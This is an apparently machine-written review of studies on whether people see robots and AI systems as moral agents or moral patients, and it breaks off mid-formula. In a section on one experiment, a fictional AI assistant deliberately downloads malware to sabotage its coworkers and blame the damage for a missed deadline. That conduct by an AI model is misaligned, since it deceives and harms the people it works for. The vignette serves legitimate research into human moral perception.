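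The scenarios covered care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty, the six domains of moral concern in moral foundations theory. In her 2024 paper on the moral mind heuristic, Banks reports that the positive relation held across these domains, for both good and bad treatment. It is therefore not limited to stories about injury, such as the one in which Dr. Richardson stabs George.

Participants who saw the robot as more of a moral patient also trusted it more, again regardless of the domain and the treatment. Banks suggests that a robot may look subordinate or vulnerable when people act on it, which makes it easier to trust. But a subordinate, vulnerable robot should also look like less of a moral agent, and these participants saw more agency in it. Some people may simply think better of robots than others do and rate them higher on everything.

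The result is weaker evidence against typecasting than it looks. As with George, comparing good and bad treatment can't test typecasting, because the robot is a patient either way. The only other evidence is a correlation across observers, which can be positive even when typecasting occurs. Banks's later summary gives only the direction of the correlation, not its size.

### How Banks measures agency and patiency

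The meaning of the correlation also depends on the questions. Banks published a scale of perceived moral agency in 2019. It has ten items in two groups, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), an entry in an online catalog of questionnaires for robot research. The morality items cover reasoning about right and wrong and having a feeling for it. The dependency items cover reliance on programming or human control. These items are scored in reverse, so someone who believes that a robot can only carry out its program rates it high on dependency, which counts as low agency.

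For her 2024 studies, Banks reduced the measure to one statement, "Ray is capable of morality", where Ray is the robot's name.

Banks and Bowman (2023), in *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, developed a matching scale for patiency. They took the data for one of their three studies from a larger project with Koban and Haggadone, so the scale and the 2022 experiment are probably closely connected. The scale has 18 items, three for each moral domain. The table paraphrases two items per domain from the full list in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)*.

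| Domain | People should ... |
|---|---|
| Care | take its opinions into account; help it reach its goals |
| Fairness | treat it as an equal; speak up for its equal rights |
| Authority | respect it; obey it |
| Loyalty | give it a devoted protector; support its purpose |
| Purity | keep violent or lewd media away from it; shield it from the harsh realities of humanity |
| Liberty | program it to be free; release it from other people's control |

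All 18 items are about how people should treat the robot, not what it feels. They fit the definition of a moral patient better than a question about pain does, but a participant can agree with many of them and still believe that the robot feels nothing.

Several of the items are also about respecting the robot as an agent. It makes little sense to consider a robot's opinions or help it achieve its goals unless one thinks it has opinions and goals. The liberty items in particular overlap with the agency scale, because a participant who thinks a robot can only follow its program will probably see no point in freeing it from control. Such overlap would produce a positive correlation between the two scales even if typecasting were true.

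A baby is about as clear a moral patient as there is, but nobody thinks a baby should be obeyed or admired for its skills. A wise old judge would score much higher on those two items. The items about a devoted protector and the harsh realities of humanity are closer to what Gray and Wegner meant by a patient, so typecasting is most likely to appear there. If ratings on even those items rise with perceived agency, the objection about overlap is much weaker.

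### A scale that rewards good behavior

Banks's moral agency scale seems to measure partly whether a robot is good, although Banks defines moral agency as a capacity for both good and bad. Under that definition, a treacherous robot should be able to score as high as a kind one. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants rated a chatbot on Banks's scale and on separate items about moral and immoral actions. The agency ratings correlated at .65 with the ratings for moral actions and at −.56 with those for immoral actions. The correlations for a human assistant were almost the same, at .64 and −.58.

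A robot version of Hitler would probably score low on Banks's scale, whereas Gray and Wegner's agency score could be equally high for Hitler and Mother Teresa. A correlation between a robot's apparent goodness and the respect people think it deserves is unsurprising. It doesn't straightforwardly contradict typecasting, because the theory predicts lower patiency for both very good and very bad agents, and a linear correlation wouldn't show that pattern.

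Banks's earlier research supports the same conclusion. In two 2021 studies, she had a robot answer one dilemma for each moral domain and one with no moral content. The robot was a Robothespian, a human-sized android with a face projected onto its head. Other participants saw a woman give the same answers. For each participant, the answers to the moral dilemmas either all upheld moral norms or all violated them. In the first study, 402 American adults watched the answers on video. In the second, 92 people came to a laboratory and read the dilemmas aloud to the robot or the woman.

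In both studies, the worse participants thought the robot's answers were, the lower they tended to rate its capacity for morality and the less they trusted it. But in the laboratory, participants held the speaker more responsible for bad answers than for good ones in every domain except loyalty. Bad answers therefore went with higher perceived responsibility but lower ratings of moral capacity. Khamitov and colleagues suggested that something similar may happen with human wrongdoers.

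These studies show how a robot's behavior affects ratings of its moral agency. They didn't measure moral patiency, so they can't show whether a robot that gives wicked answers seems less vulnerable to harm.

### The moral mind heuristic

Banks proposes that when people first meet a robot, they form a single impression and use it to judge whether the robot has a mind, whether it can act morally, whether anyone can harm it and whether to trust it. She calls this the moral mind heuristic, where a heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. She took the positive relation in the 2022 experiment as one reason to expect people to use this shortcut.

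If she is right, typecasting should not appear in first impressions of robots, because observers who base both judgments on one impression can't rate a robot high on one and low on the other. She set three conditions for the heuristic. The four judgments must rise and fall together, a suitable cue must strengthen the impression, and the impression must affect some further judgment.

Study 1 tested the first condition with 422 American adults. Each read a message that affirmed or denied one of the four qualities in a robot they were about to see. One message, for example, said the robot had "NO AUTHENTIC INTELLIGENCE". They then watched a video in which Ray, a Robothespian, introduced itself without making clear whether it had any of the four qualities. Finally, they rated four statements from 1 to 7: that Ray has a mind, is capable of morality, can experience pain and is trustworthy.

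All the ratings correlated positively with each other, at between .17 and .51, so participants who thought Ray more capable of morality also tended to think it more capable of pain. The most strongly correlated pair of ratings shared about 26% of their variance, and the most weakly correlated pair shared 3%. Single questions are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but 3% is very little for two answers that supposedly come from one impression.

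Messages that affirmed a quality raised the ratings, and messages that denied one lowered them. Banks found no significant difference between the four qualities (p = .058) and concludes that the judgments rise or fall together whichever quality the message mentions.

That conclusion doesn't follow from this test. Suppose the messages about pain changed only the pain rating, raising it by a point when they affirmed pain and lowering it by a point when they denied it. A test that compares the four qualities but combines affirming and denying messages would show no difference, because the two changes would cancel out. The degrees of freedom in the paper indicate that Banks ran a test of this kind. She also reports that each quality got its highest ratings when a message affirmed it and its lowest when a message denied it. The messages therefore affected some judgments more than others.

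Study 1 nevertheless comes close to a test of typecasting. Some participants read that the robot was a moral agent and others that it was not, so comparing their pain ratings would show whether more agency means less patiency. The paper doesn't report that comparison, but it does report that the ratings clustered closely for messages about moral agency (a difference of 0.26 points) and that messages affirming and denying it produced ratings 0.9 points apart. Such close clustering would be unlikely if pain had fallen while the other three ratings rose, so these figures suggest that belief in the robot's moral agency did not make it seem less sensitive to pain. Banks has published the data, so anyone could make the comparison directly.

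### A robot and a woman on video

Study 2 compared the robot with a human. Its 400 participants first evaluated a magazine cover in a supposedly unrelated task. One group saw a *Popular Science* cover with headlines about ethical robots, including one about robots "so good + decent", and the other saw a *Bazaar* cover with Kylie Jenner on it. All participants then watched either the robot video from Study 1 or one in which a woman, also called Ray, gave nearly the same introduction and copied the robot's delivery and movements.

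Banks averaged the four ratings into a combined score:

| Cover | Robot | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| *Bazaar* | 2.83 | 5.68 |
| *Popular Science* | 2.99 | 5.33 |

The robot cover narrowed the gap between the robot and the woman from 2.85 to 2.34 points. Banks takes this as evidence that the cover made the heuristic easier to use. The change was statistically significant (p = .032) but explained only half a percent of the variance. Most of the narrowing came from the woman's score, which fell by 0.35 points, while the robot's rose by 0.16. An article about decent robots might well make a stiff, robotic woman seem slightly less impressive, but the heuristic was not supposed to explain that effect.

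Banks predicted that the four judgments would correlate more strongly for the robot than for the woman, because people have little practice judging robots and so should rely more on a shortcut. Instead, the correlations were slightly weaker for the robot, ranging from .24 to .62, compared with .35 to .73 for the woman.

Participants who thought the woman more capable of morality also thought her more capable of pain. This is the most important result of the three studies for typecasting, because Gray and Wegner developed the theory for people. Banks's argument for a special heuristic rests partly on the idea that agency and patiency are inversely related for humans and positively related for robots, but she found a positive relation for both when she used the same questions.

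Typecasting could be wrong about humans as well, at least when people judge one person who has done nothing good or bad, or correlations of this kind may be unable to detect typecasting in anyone. Nobody seriously doubts that a healthy woman can feel pain, so differences in ratings of her capacity for pain probably reflect how warmly participants responded to her, or how readily they use the top of a scale. Both would also affect ratings of her morality. In either case, a positive correlation for a robot is no reason to think that people apply different moral rules to robots.

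The last part of Study 2 measured social distance by asking participants how close they would want to stand to Ray, what relationship they could imagine and how much they would tell Ray about themselves. They wanted more distance from the robot (3.40 on a scale from 1 to 6) than from the woman (2.75). Each extra point on the combined score was associated with about 0.4 points less distance, as the third condition for the heuristic requires. But participants rated Ray and chose a distance in the same survey, so a general liking for Ray could explain both answers.

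Banks also reports a direct effect of seeing a robot, separate from the combined score. The effect's sign means that, at the same combined score, participants would want about 0.4 points less distance from the robot than from the woman, although Banks describes it as a preference for more distance. Few participants can have rated the robot as highly as others rated the woman, so the estimate rests on very little data. Still, it suggests that people wanted distance from the robot because they saw little mind, morality or trustworthiness in it.

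### A robot in the room

In Study 3, Banks repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 42 students, who met either the robot or the woman in person. A member of the research team controlled the robot from out of sight, and the same person played the human Ray. The questions were the same as before, but on paper and in a fixed order.

The four ratings of the robot were no longer consistent with one another. The table compares the videos with the live meetings, and its last column gives omega, which measures how strongly several items reflect something they have in common. Omega runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least .7 before they combine items into one score.

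| Who participants saw | Average combined score | Correlations between the four ratings | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on video | 2.83 and 2.99 | .24 to .62 | .80 |
| Woman on video | 5.68 and 5.33 | .35 to .73 | .86 |
| Robot in person | 2.99 | None significant | .56 |
| Woman in person | 4.11 | .49 to .61, and one not significant | .76 |

The magazine covers also made no difference this time (average scores of 3.50 and 3.49). Banks abandoned the planned analysis because an average of four unrelated answers does not measure any one thing. Her data therefore do not show that people use the heuristic when they meet a robot in person.

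Chance could explain part of the change. About 21 students saw the robot in person, and in a group that small a correlation has to exceed roughly .43 to be significant. The weakest correlation from the robot video, .24, would usually not be significant in such a group even if nothing had changed. But the reliability figures imply that the average correlation dropped from about .5 on video to about .24 in person. If it had stayed at .5, most of the six pairs should have reached significance, and none did, so the ratings probably were somewhat less correlated in person.

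The robot's average rating was no lower than on video, but the pattern within individual answers changed. Looking back over the data, Banks noticed that many participants thought the robot could hardly feel pain but rated it highly for mind or morality. This resembles the 2007 survey, in which people saw some agency in the robot Kismet but very little experience.

This result does not support typecasting. The theory predicts a negative correlation, in which the students who saw the most moral agency in the robot would also think it least able to feel pain. Banks reports no significant correlation. If almost all the students rated the robot's ability to feel pain near the bottom of the scale, those ratings varied little, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

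Banks offers several explanations. Two thirds of the students were majoring in information science, and half identified as Asian, so they differed from the online participants in technical knowledge and probably in culture. A student who knows how robots work may see no contradiction in one that follows moral rules and feels nothing. The live robot was also distracting. Its air-powered muscles hissed, and participants found its stares and darting glances unsettling. This may have made them think harder about what it was, or see it only as a machine. The black-and-white covers may also have been too dull to have any effect.

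The setting or the sample seems to have affected the woman's scores as well as the robot's. Her average fell to 4.11 in person, well below the scores on video, and students described her as awkward, rigid and unemotional. The group was too small and unusual to tell whether meeting Ray in person or being an information science student made the difference.

Study 3 raises a problem for how Banks weighs earlier evidence. When she wrote that research on agency and patiency conflicted, she gave the 2022 videos more weight than the written story by Tanibe and colleagues because viewers had observed an actual robot instead of imagining one. By the same reasoning, a study with a robot in the room should count for more than one with a robot on a screen. Banks suggests that people may treat a robot in a video as a character in a film, and that researchers might do better to study live encounters. But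 the clearest positive correlations come from video studies, which she now considers less valid.

### Robots hit with hockey sticks

Unlike these experiments, *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) compared a harmed robot with one that was neither harmed nor helped. It used promotional videos by the robotics company Boston Dynamics. Many viewers were upset in 2015 when the company released videos of employees kicking and shoving its robots to test their balance. The animal rights group PETA said that it would not lose sleep over the incident but that most reasonable people find such violence inappropriate.

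Each of the 160 participants watched one of five videos. Four showed either Atlas, a humanoid robot, or Spot, a robot shaped like a dog. In two of these, the robot displayed its abilities, such as opening a door. In the other two, a person interfered with the robot while it was trying to do something, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth video showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which served as a comparison for questions about discomfort and attitudes toward AI.

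Küster and colleagues measured agency with seven items and patiency with two. The agency items were much the same as in Swiderska and Küster's experiments with attacking robots, so they mainly covered agency as a dimension of mind and included little about moral agency. The patiency items were about whether the robot should be treated with compassion and fairness and whether it deserved protection from harm. The researchers compared group averages and did not report how the two measures correlated.

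On average, participants thought that Atlas deserved more compassion and protection when they had seen someone hit it than when they had not (p = .002), so they saw it as more of a moral patient after the attack. Typecasting predicts that they should then see it as having less agency, but Küster and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived agency for either robot.

This is a fairer test than comparing a stabbed George with a re-oiled one, because nobody was harming or helping the robots in the other videos. But only about 65 people saw a harmed robot and about as many saw an unharmed one, too few to detect a small drop in perceived agency. The videos also differed in more than the harm, since a robot that someone keeps knocking off balance has less chance to show what it can do than one that opens a door. That difference should have lowered the harmed robots' perceived agency even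 without typecasting, which makes the lack of a drop somewhat more convincing.

The attack on Spot hardly made participants see the robot as a moral patient. They thought it deserved about as much protection whether or not they had seen someone harm it (p = .62), and they rated the harm at 3.91 on a scale where 4 is neither right nor wrong. They may have recognized the attack as ordinary product testing. They rated the harm to Atlas somewhat worse, at 3.13.

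Harm did not make either robot seem to have more of a mind, contrary to what Ward and colleagues found with George. Participants even thought Spot less conscious when someone was abusing it than when it was opening a door. Küster and colleagues conclude that what a robot can do matters more for perceived mind than how human it looks.

They also argue that moral patiency may not depend on perceived consciousness, because participants saw Spot as more conscious but thought Atlas deserved more protection. These two findings come from different videos. Participants saw Spot as more conscious only when both robots were unharmed, and thought Atlas deserved more protection only when both were harmed. The videos of harmed robots alone support a weaker version of the argument, since participants who watched them saw the two robots as about equally conscious (p = .85) but still thought Atlas deserved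 more protection (p = .006).

Even the weaker version matters for typecasting, because researchers often measure patiency by asking how much an entity can feel. People's views on whether a robot should be protected can evidently change without any detectable change in the mind they see in it. A study that finds no effect on experience or pain may therefore miss an effect on patiency, and the reverse could also happen.

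### Studies since 2024

No video or live study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured both perceived moral agency and perceived moral patiency. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (Banks, 2025) examined whether a robot's shape affects how people perceive its moral patiency. Banks reanalyzed 1,395 stories that 465 people had written about moral and immoral treatment of robots, so the study again relied on imagined events.

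*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* used still pictures to compare how five- and six-year-olds in a Chinese city judge humans and robots. It acknowledges that a motionless robot may seem less able to act, respond and feel than a moving one. If so, still pictures would lower ratings of both agency and experience, and an analysis that combined pictures and videos could find a positive correlation between the two that came entirely from the format. Banks's studies avoid this problem because everyone in a given study saw the robot in the same way, but the problem would affect any attempt to pool her results with those from drawings and stories.

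## Studies of chatbots, self-driving cars and other AI systems

Researchers can avoid mixing formats by presenting many entities in the same way. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* did this in a survey covering 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. The survey was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. The 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated about half of the entities after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each one.

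Participants answered two questions about each of four qualities on scales from 0 to 100. Agency meant making plans and exercising self-control, and experience meant feeling pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved.

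The table gives average ratings where the paper's text states them, and a description otherwise.

| Entity | Moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 94.28 | 95.39 |
| Corporation | Very high | Moderate |
| River | Very low | High |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | 54.58, the highest of the AIs | Fourth among the AIs |
| Jennie, a robot puppy | Well below the car | 35.92, the highest of the AIs |
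| ChatGPT | About the same as a cat | Below an ant |
| Roomba | 23.20, the lowest of the AIs | 18.41, the lowest of the AIs |

Participants rated the Tesla about as high in moral agency as a chimpanzee. The researchers suggest that this reflects how much harm a car can do. That seems likely, because one of the two questions asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, so the rating may partly measure how dangerous an entity is.

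The average scores for the 26 entities include examples for and against typecasting. The river is a moral patient with hardly any moral agency, and the corporation has more moral agency than patiency. But adult humans score near the top on both agency and patiency, and rocks and plates score near the bottom on both.

Among the AIs alone, the rankings for moral agency and moral patiency seem more positively than negatively related. Roomba ranked last on both, and the chess program AlphaZero was also low on both. The Tesla and the humanoid robot Sophia were among the top four on both. Jennie is the main exception, ranking first for moral patiency but outside the top four for moral agency.

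The paper's main text does not report the correlation between moral agency and moral patiency, but the researchers published their data, so anyone could calculate it. Their factor analysis supported treating the two as separate qualities. This counts slightly against Banks's idea that people judge a robot from a single impression, though separate qualities can still be strongly correlated.

### Agency, experience and moral concern

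The researchers instead ran regressions, which estimate how one rating differs when another is higher and the rest stay the same. For the 14 AIs, they found:

moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

Suppose a participant rates two AIs at 10 for experience, but rates one at 20 for agency and the other at 40. The formula predicts a moral patiency of about 25.5 for the first and 29.5 for the second, so more agency goes with slightly more moral patiency.

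Point for point, experience has more than twice the effect of agency on moral patiency. But participants saw so little experience in any of the AIs that it can't explain much of the difference between them. Roomba averaged 4.86 for experience and Jennie averaged 16.87. According to the formula, that gap accounts for only about 5 of the 17.5 points between them in moral patiency. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency all have a physical body, and the researchers suggest that this also matters, but Roomba has one too.

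They ran the same analysis for moral agency:

moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

The more feeling participants saw in an AI, the more moral agency they attributed to it, whereas typecasting predicts a negative relationship between the two.

Another pair of regressions covered all 26 entities and estimated separate effects for AIs and other entities. The table shows how many points of moral agency or moral patiency went with each extra point of agency or experience.

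| Extra point of | Moral agency of AIs | Moral agency of other entities | Moral patiency of AIs | Moral patiency of other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Experience | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Agency was about twice as strongly associated with moral patiency for AIs as for other entities. The researchers suggest that the roles of agency and experience become less distinct when an entity can have one without the other. Perhaps people who doubt that an AI feels anything treat its ability to plan as a sign that it matters morally. But the estimates for AIs depend on the statistical model. The effect of experience on their moral agency is 0.26 in an analysis of AIs alone and 0.10 in an analysis of all entities.

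None of these regressions tests moral agency against moral patiency, because the agency ratings concern planning and self-control. This matters because participants gave Cicero, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, the most agency of any AI but the third lowest moral agency. They evidently didn't think that being good at strategy makes a program responsible for harm.

As in Banks's studies, some people may give high ratings to everything, and the regressions only partly control for this. Nobody in the survey read about an AI doing anything good or bad, so the AIs never took on the moral role that is supposed to trigger typecasting.

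### An assistant that sabotages its coworkers

*The AI Double Standard* reports two experiments in which an AI acts. In Study 1, 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for falling behind. Coworkers couldn't do their jobs, and many got scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant followed standard procedure to download software it needed, and everyone kept working.

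Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do six kinds of good deed, such as risking injury to save someone, and six kinds of bad deed, such as breaking the law against orders. The researchers call these scores positive and negative moral agency. Six more items, such as whether the assistant deserved respect, measured moral patiency.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 684 people and a few changes. The assistant was now named Ezal, a name the researchers chose because it sounded neither very human nor very robotic. The story called Ezal a "human assistant" or a "smart artificial assistant" without defining either term. Participants also rated humans and AIs in general, whereas those in Study 1 had rated only chatbot assistants or only human assistants as a group.

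The table shows average ratings of the assistant on a scale from 1 to 7, with the neutral version before the immoral one.

| Rating | Chatbot, Study 1 | Human, Study 1 | AI, Study 2 | Human, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to do bad deeds | 2.63 to 4.53 | 2.67 to 5.30 | 2.38 to 5.17 | 2.70 to 5.58 |
| Likely to do good deeds | 4.45 to 3.58 | 5.08 to 2.96 | 4.71 to 3.16 | 4.97 to 2.70 |
| Moral patiency | Fell | Fell | 4.89 to 3.64 | 6.45 to 4.76 |

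The table leaves out Study 1's averages for moral patiency because the printed figures can't be right. They show the chatbot's moral patiency rising from 3.23 to 3.45 after the sabotage, although the text says it fell. Three of the four figures are also identical to those for chatbot and human assistants as groups, so the paper probably repeats them by mistake. The test statistics imply an average drop of about 0.8 standard deviations, or roughly one point.

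The paper also says that in Study 1 the sabotage raised negative moral agency more for the chatbot than for the human, but the averages show the opposite.

In both studies, the researchers report that the human lost more moral patiency than the AI, but the human also started with a higher rating. In Study 2, each rating fell by a little under a third of the distance between its neutral level and the bottom of the scale. A human who had sabotaged his coworkers still received about as much moral concern (4.76) as an AI that had done nothing wrong (4.89).

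### Typecasting or disapproval

These results are consistent with typecasting, because the assistant became more of a wrongdoer and less of a moral patient. But they may only show that people think a saboteur deserves less respect. The experiments didn't test whether participants also thought the assistant would suffer less if mistreated, which would be better evidence for typecasting.

The agency ratings are also weak evidence about whether the assistant seemed more capable of moral action overall. Typecasting concerns someone's capacity to do right or wrong, but these items measured how someone is likely to behave. After the sabotage, participants expected more bad deeds and fewer good ones, as anyone would after learning that a colleague was dishonest.

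The researchers asked participants how much they liked the assistant, and report that their results held when they adjusted for this and several other characteristics. This makes simple dislike a less likely explanation, but one question measures liking imprecisely, and people can disapprove of someone they like.

*The AI Double Standard* also describes earlier research by Yu and colleagues, in which people had less sympathy for immoral people in need, even when the misdeeds hadn't caused the suffering. Typecasting could explain this too, as could dehumanization.

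The ratings of the wider groups fit disapproval somewhat better. In Study 2, participants who read about sabotage by an AI rated AIs in general lower in moral patiency (3.65) than participants who read the neutral version (4.28). Sabotage by a human made no significant difference to the ratings of humans in general (6.34, against 6.59 for the neutral version). The "double standard" in the paper's title refers to this contrast. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, and so hold one AI's actions against all of them.

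The other AIs hadn't harmed anyone, so it is hard to see why participants would typecast them as agents. Distrust explains the same result without any theory of moral roles, though participants may have cast all AIs as potential wrongdoers, since they also expected more bad deeds from AIs in general after the sabotage (3.61 against 2.51).

Testing a praiseworthy act would help distinguish typecasting from disapproval and dehumanization. For example, Ezal could notice the malicious software and work all night to save everybody's files. Under typecasting, Ezal should seem less of a moral patient than the assistant who followed procedure, because the effect is the same for good and bad acts. Disapproval and dehumanization give no reason to expect this drop. The researchers suggest studying positive acts in future work, though mainly to see whether they affect opinions of other AIs.

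Participants in the experiment should rate what Ezal deserves separately from how much Ezal would suffer, since a good deed could raise one rating and lower the other.

### AIs that act on moral judgments

An experiment by Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) comes close to including the good agent missing from other studies. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, they showed 1,163 Americans descriptions of two imaginary AIs side by side and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 such choices.

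In this conjoint experiment, the researchers randomly set the level of each AI's features, such as autonomy, intelligence and physical appearance. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features. If participants choose AIs with a certain feature more often, the feature itself must be the reason, because AIs with and without it are otherwise alike on average.

The table shows how much more often participants chose an AI that had a feature "to a great extent" than one that had it "not at all". For the body, it compares a human-like body with no body.

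| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments about right and wrong | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

Acting on moral judgments had the largest effect, though not significantly larger than expressing emotions. Even acting on them "somewhat" added 11.3 points. Ladak and colleagues group the top four features as prosocial, meaning that they help an AI get along with people. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and so give it moral concern only if it seems to have good intentions.

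People were more reluctant to harm an AI that acted on moral judgments to a great extent than one that never did. An AI that often acts on moral judgments comes close to the definition of a moral agent, so this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people feel less moral concern for good agents. Unlike the correlations in the 2025 survey, the result is causal, because the researchers decided which AIs acted on moral judgments.

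The result may differ from that of Gray and Wegner's experiment with the painful tablets because their instructions drew attention to sensitivity, while Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be to cause harm. People may want to protect a good AI without thinking that it feels more than others do. The method of comparison can't explain the difference, because participants in both studies compared two characters at a time.

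The experiment's wording also combines moral agency with goodness, because most readers will assume that an AI that acts on moral judgments is good. The experiment included no AI that understood right from wrong and chose to do wrong. If people protected that AI too, moral agency itself would seem to increase concern, whereas protecting only the good AI would look more like a reward for good behavior.

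Another possibility is that a conscience makes an AI seem human. In a follow-up with 20 people, almost half said they had chosen AIs whose features made them seem more human. That could explain why so many different features increased concern, including a program's complexity, which has no obvious connection with goodness or suffering.

The choices also don't show how much people care about any of these AIs, because participants had to pick one of the two even if they cared about neither. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* also acknowledges that such hypothetical preferences may not match what people do.

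Ladak and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Flanagan and colleagues with a similar result. Children gave more moral consideration to robots they thought had more moral responsibility. This is only a correlation, but it involves moral responsibility rather than general agency.

### Recent research on AI assistants

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, used almost the same agency and experience questions as the 2025 survey. Participants answered them about the chatbots they use, such as ChatGPT and Claude. None of these questions was about whether anyone could wrong a chatbot.

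PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study of whether people attribute moral agency and moral emotions to a chatbot after a brief conversation. Moral emotions don't fit neatly into either of the typecasting hypothesis's two categories, moral agent and moral patient. Guilt, for example, is a feeling, but the person who feels it is the one who has done wrong.

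*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a 2026 conference, comes closer to testing typecasting. It reports four experiments with 2,702 people in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In one version, Corion can't turn itself on. In another, it wakes up when a breeze cools the room, loses interest in its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat.

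In Experiment 1, with 254 participants, those who read about the autonomous Corion rated it about 30 points higher on its ability to sense and feel, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also agreed more that AIs deserve respect and protection from damage, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In Experiment 2, the researchers described Corion's senses and feelings instead of its autonomy, and participants who read that it had them rated it as more autonomous, by about 37 points.

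Each perception therefore raised the other. An assistant that decides to read about the wind shows only general agency, because it has done nothing right or wrong. Typecasting is about moral agency, so this result is not strong evidence against it.

The description of the autonomous Corion may also imply that it has feelings, since something that stops working because it notices a breeze sounds curious, and perhaps bored. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing AI as more autonomous made people think it was less capable of pain and pleasure. Whether autonomy makes an AI seem more or less able to feel may therefore depend on what the AI does with it.

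The questions about moral concern were also about robots and AIs in general, not Corion. Participants who had just read about an impressive assistant may have thought more highly of the whole category. The ratings don't show whether they would object more to harming Corion in particular.

Experiments 3 and 4 combined the two descriptions, so the assistant Corion could be described as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. In Experiment 3, with 741 participants, adding autonomy to a sentient Corion made no significant difference to how well participants thought people should treat AIs, a measure of moral concern. But adding it to a Corion described as unable to feel anything raised that rating. The same increase appeared in Experiment 4, with 1,451 participants.

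## Why the robot studies disagree

The studies differ in much more than their medium. Banks describes the conflict as one between written stories, where she thinks typecasting appears, and videos, where perceived moral agency and patiency rise together.

The table covers the main studies of both perceptions in a robot or other AI. It leaves out studies that measured only one, such as Küster and Swiderska's, which used pictures of a taser and a flower. In the column on what "inverse relation" means, "change" means that the researchers varied what participants learned and compared the results. "Observers" means that they compared ratings from different people who judged the same AI, and "entities" means that they also compared AIs with each other.

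| Study | AI's role | Medium | Agency measure | Patiency measure | Meaning tested | Relation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieringa and colleagues | Patient | Text | Planning, memory and similar abilities | Pain | Change | None: pain rose, agency did not change significantly |
| Wieringa and colleagues | Patient | Text | As above | Pain | Observers | Weakly positive |
| Tanibe and colleagues | Patient | Text | As above | Pleasure, moral rights | Change | Not reported |
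| Swiderska and Küster, Experiment 1 | Agent | Text | As above | Feelings | Change | None: only agency differed |
| Swiderska and Küster, Experiment 2 | Agent | Pictures | As above | Feelings | Change | None: only feelings differed |
| Swiderska and Küster, Experiment 3 | Agent | Animation | As above | Feelings | Change | Positive |
| Küster and colleagues | Patient | Video of real robots | As above | Deserves compassion and protection | Change | None: only patiency differed, for one robot |
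| Banks, Koban and Haggadone | Patient | Video of a real robot | Moral agency | Deserves moral consideration | Observers | Positive |
| Banks, Studies 1 and 2 | Neither | Video of a real robot | Capable of morality | Can experience pain | Observers | Positive |
| Banks, Study 3 | Neither | Live robot | Capable of morality | Can experience pain | Observers | None significant |
| *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* | Neither | Pictures and text | Responsibility, wrongness of harming a person | Pain and pleasure | Observers and entities | Positive |
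| *The AI Double Standard* | Agent | Text | Expected good and bad deeds | Deserves respect | Change | Inverse for bad deeds, positive for good deeds |
| Ladak and colleagues | Agent | Text | Acts on moral judgments | Wrong to harm | Change | Positive |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Neither | Text | Autonomy | Sensing and feeling | Change | Positive |

The only inverse result comes from a written story, but so do several of the positive ones.

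### What changes along with the medium

Banks's contrast depends on two studies, one using the story about repairing HK-12 and the other using the 2022 videos. The robot was a patient in both, but the studies differ in every other column of the table. Even if Tanibe and colleagues had found an inverse relation, nobody could tell whether the text, the questions or the type of comparison had caused it.

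Studies that are otherwise similar tend to agree, whether they use text or video. Among people who read about George, those who saw more capacity for pain also saw slightly more agency, and the study with videos of Ray found a relationship in the same direction. When researchers compared harmed and unharmed robots, the harmed George (in text) seemed more capable of pain and the harmed Atlas (on video) seemed to deserve more protection, but neither seemed significantly less agentic.

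Swiderska and Küster used the same agency and experience scales with text, pictures and animation, so their experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the medium, but they also changed the story each time.

The medium could still matter by changing how deliberate an act looks. Participants thought the written attack was mostly accidental but saw the pictured and animated ones as intentional. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about an event, watch it on video or see it live, then ask everyone the same questions. None of the studies in the table did this.

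### How a positive correlation can hide typecasting

A simple model, not taken from any of the studies, illustrates when typecasting and a positive correlation can coexist. It uses the two rotated axes that Gray and Wegner described, one for how much mind an entity has and one for agent versus patient.

Let G be how much mind an observer grants a robot, and let D be how far the observer leans toward seeing it as an agent rather than a patient. Perceived agency (A) and perceived patiency (P) are then:

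A = G + D

P = G − D

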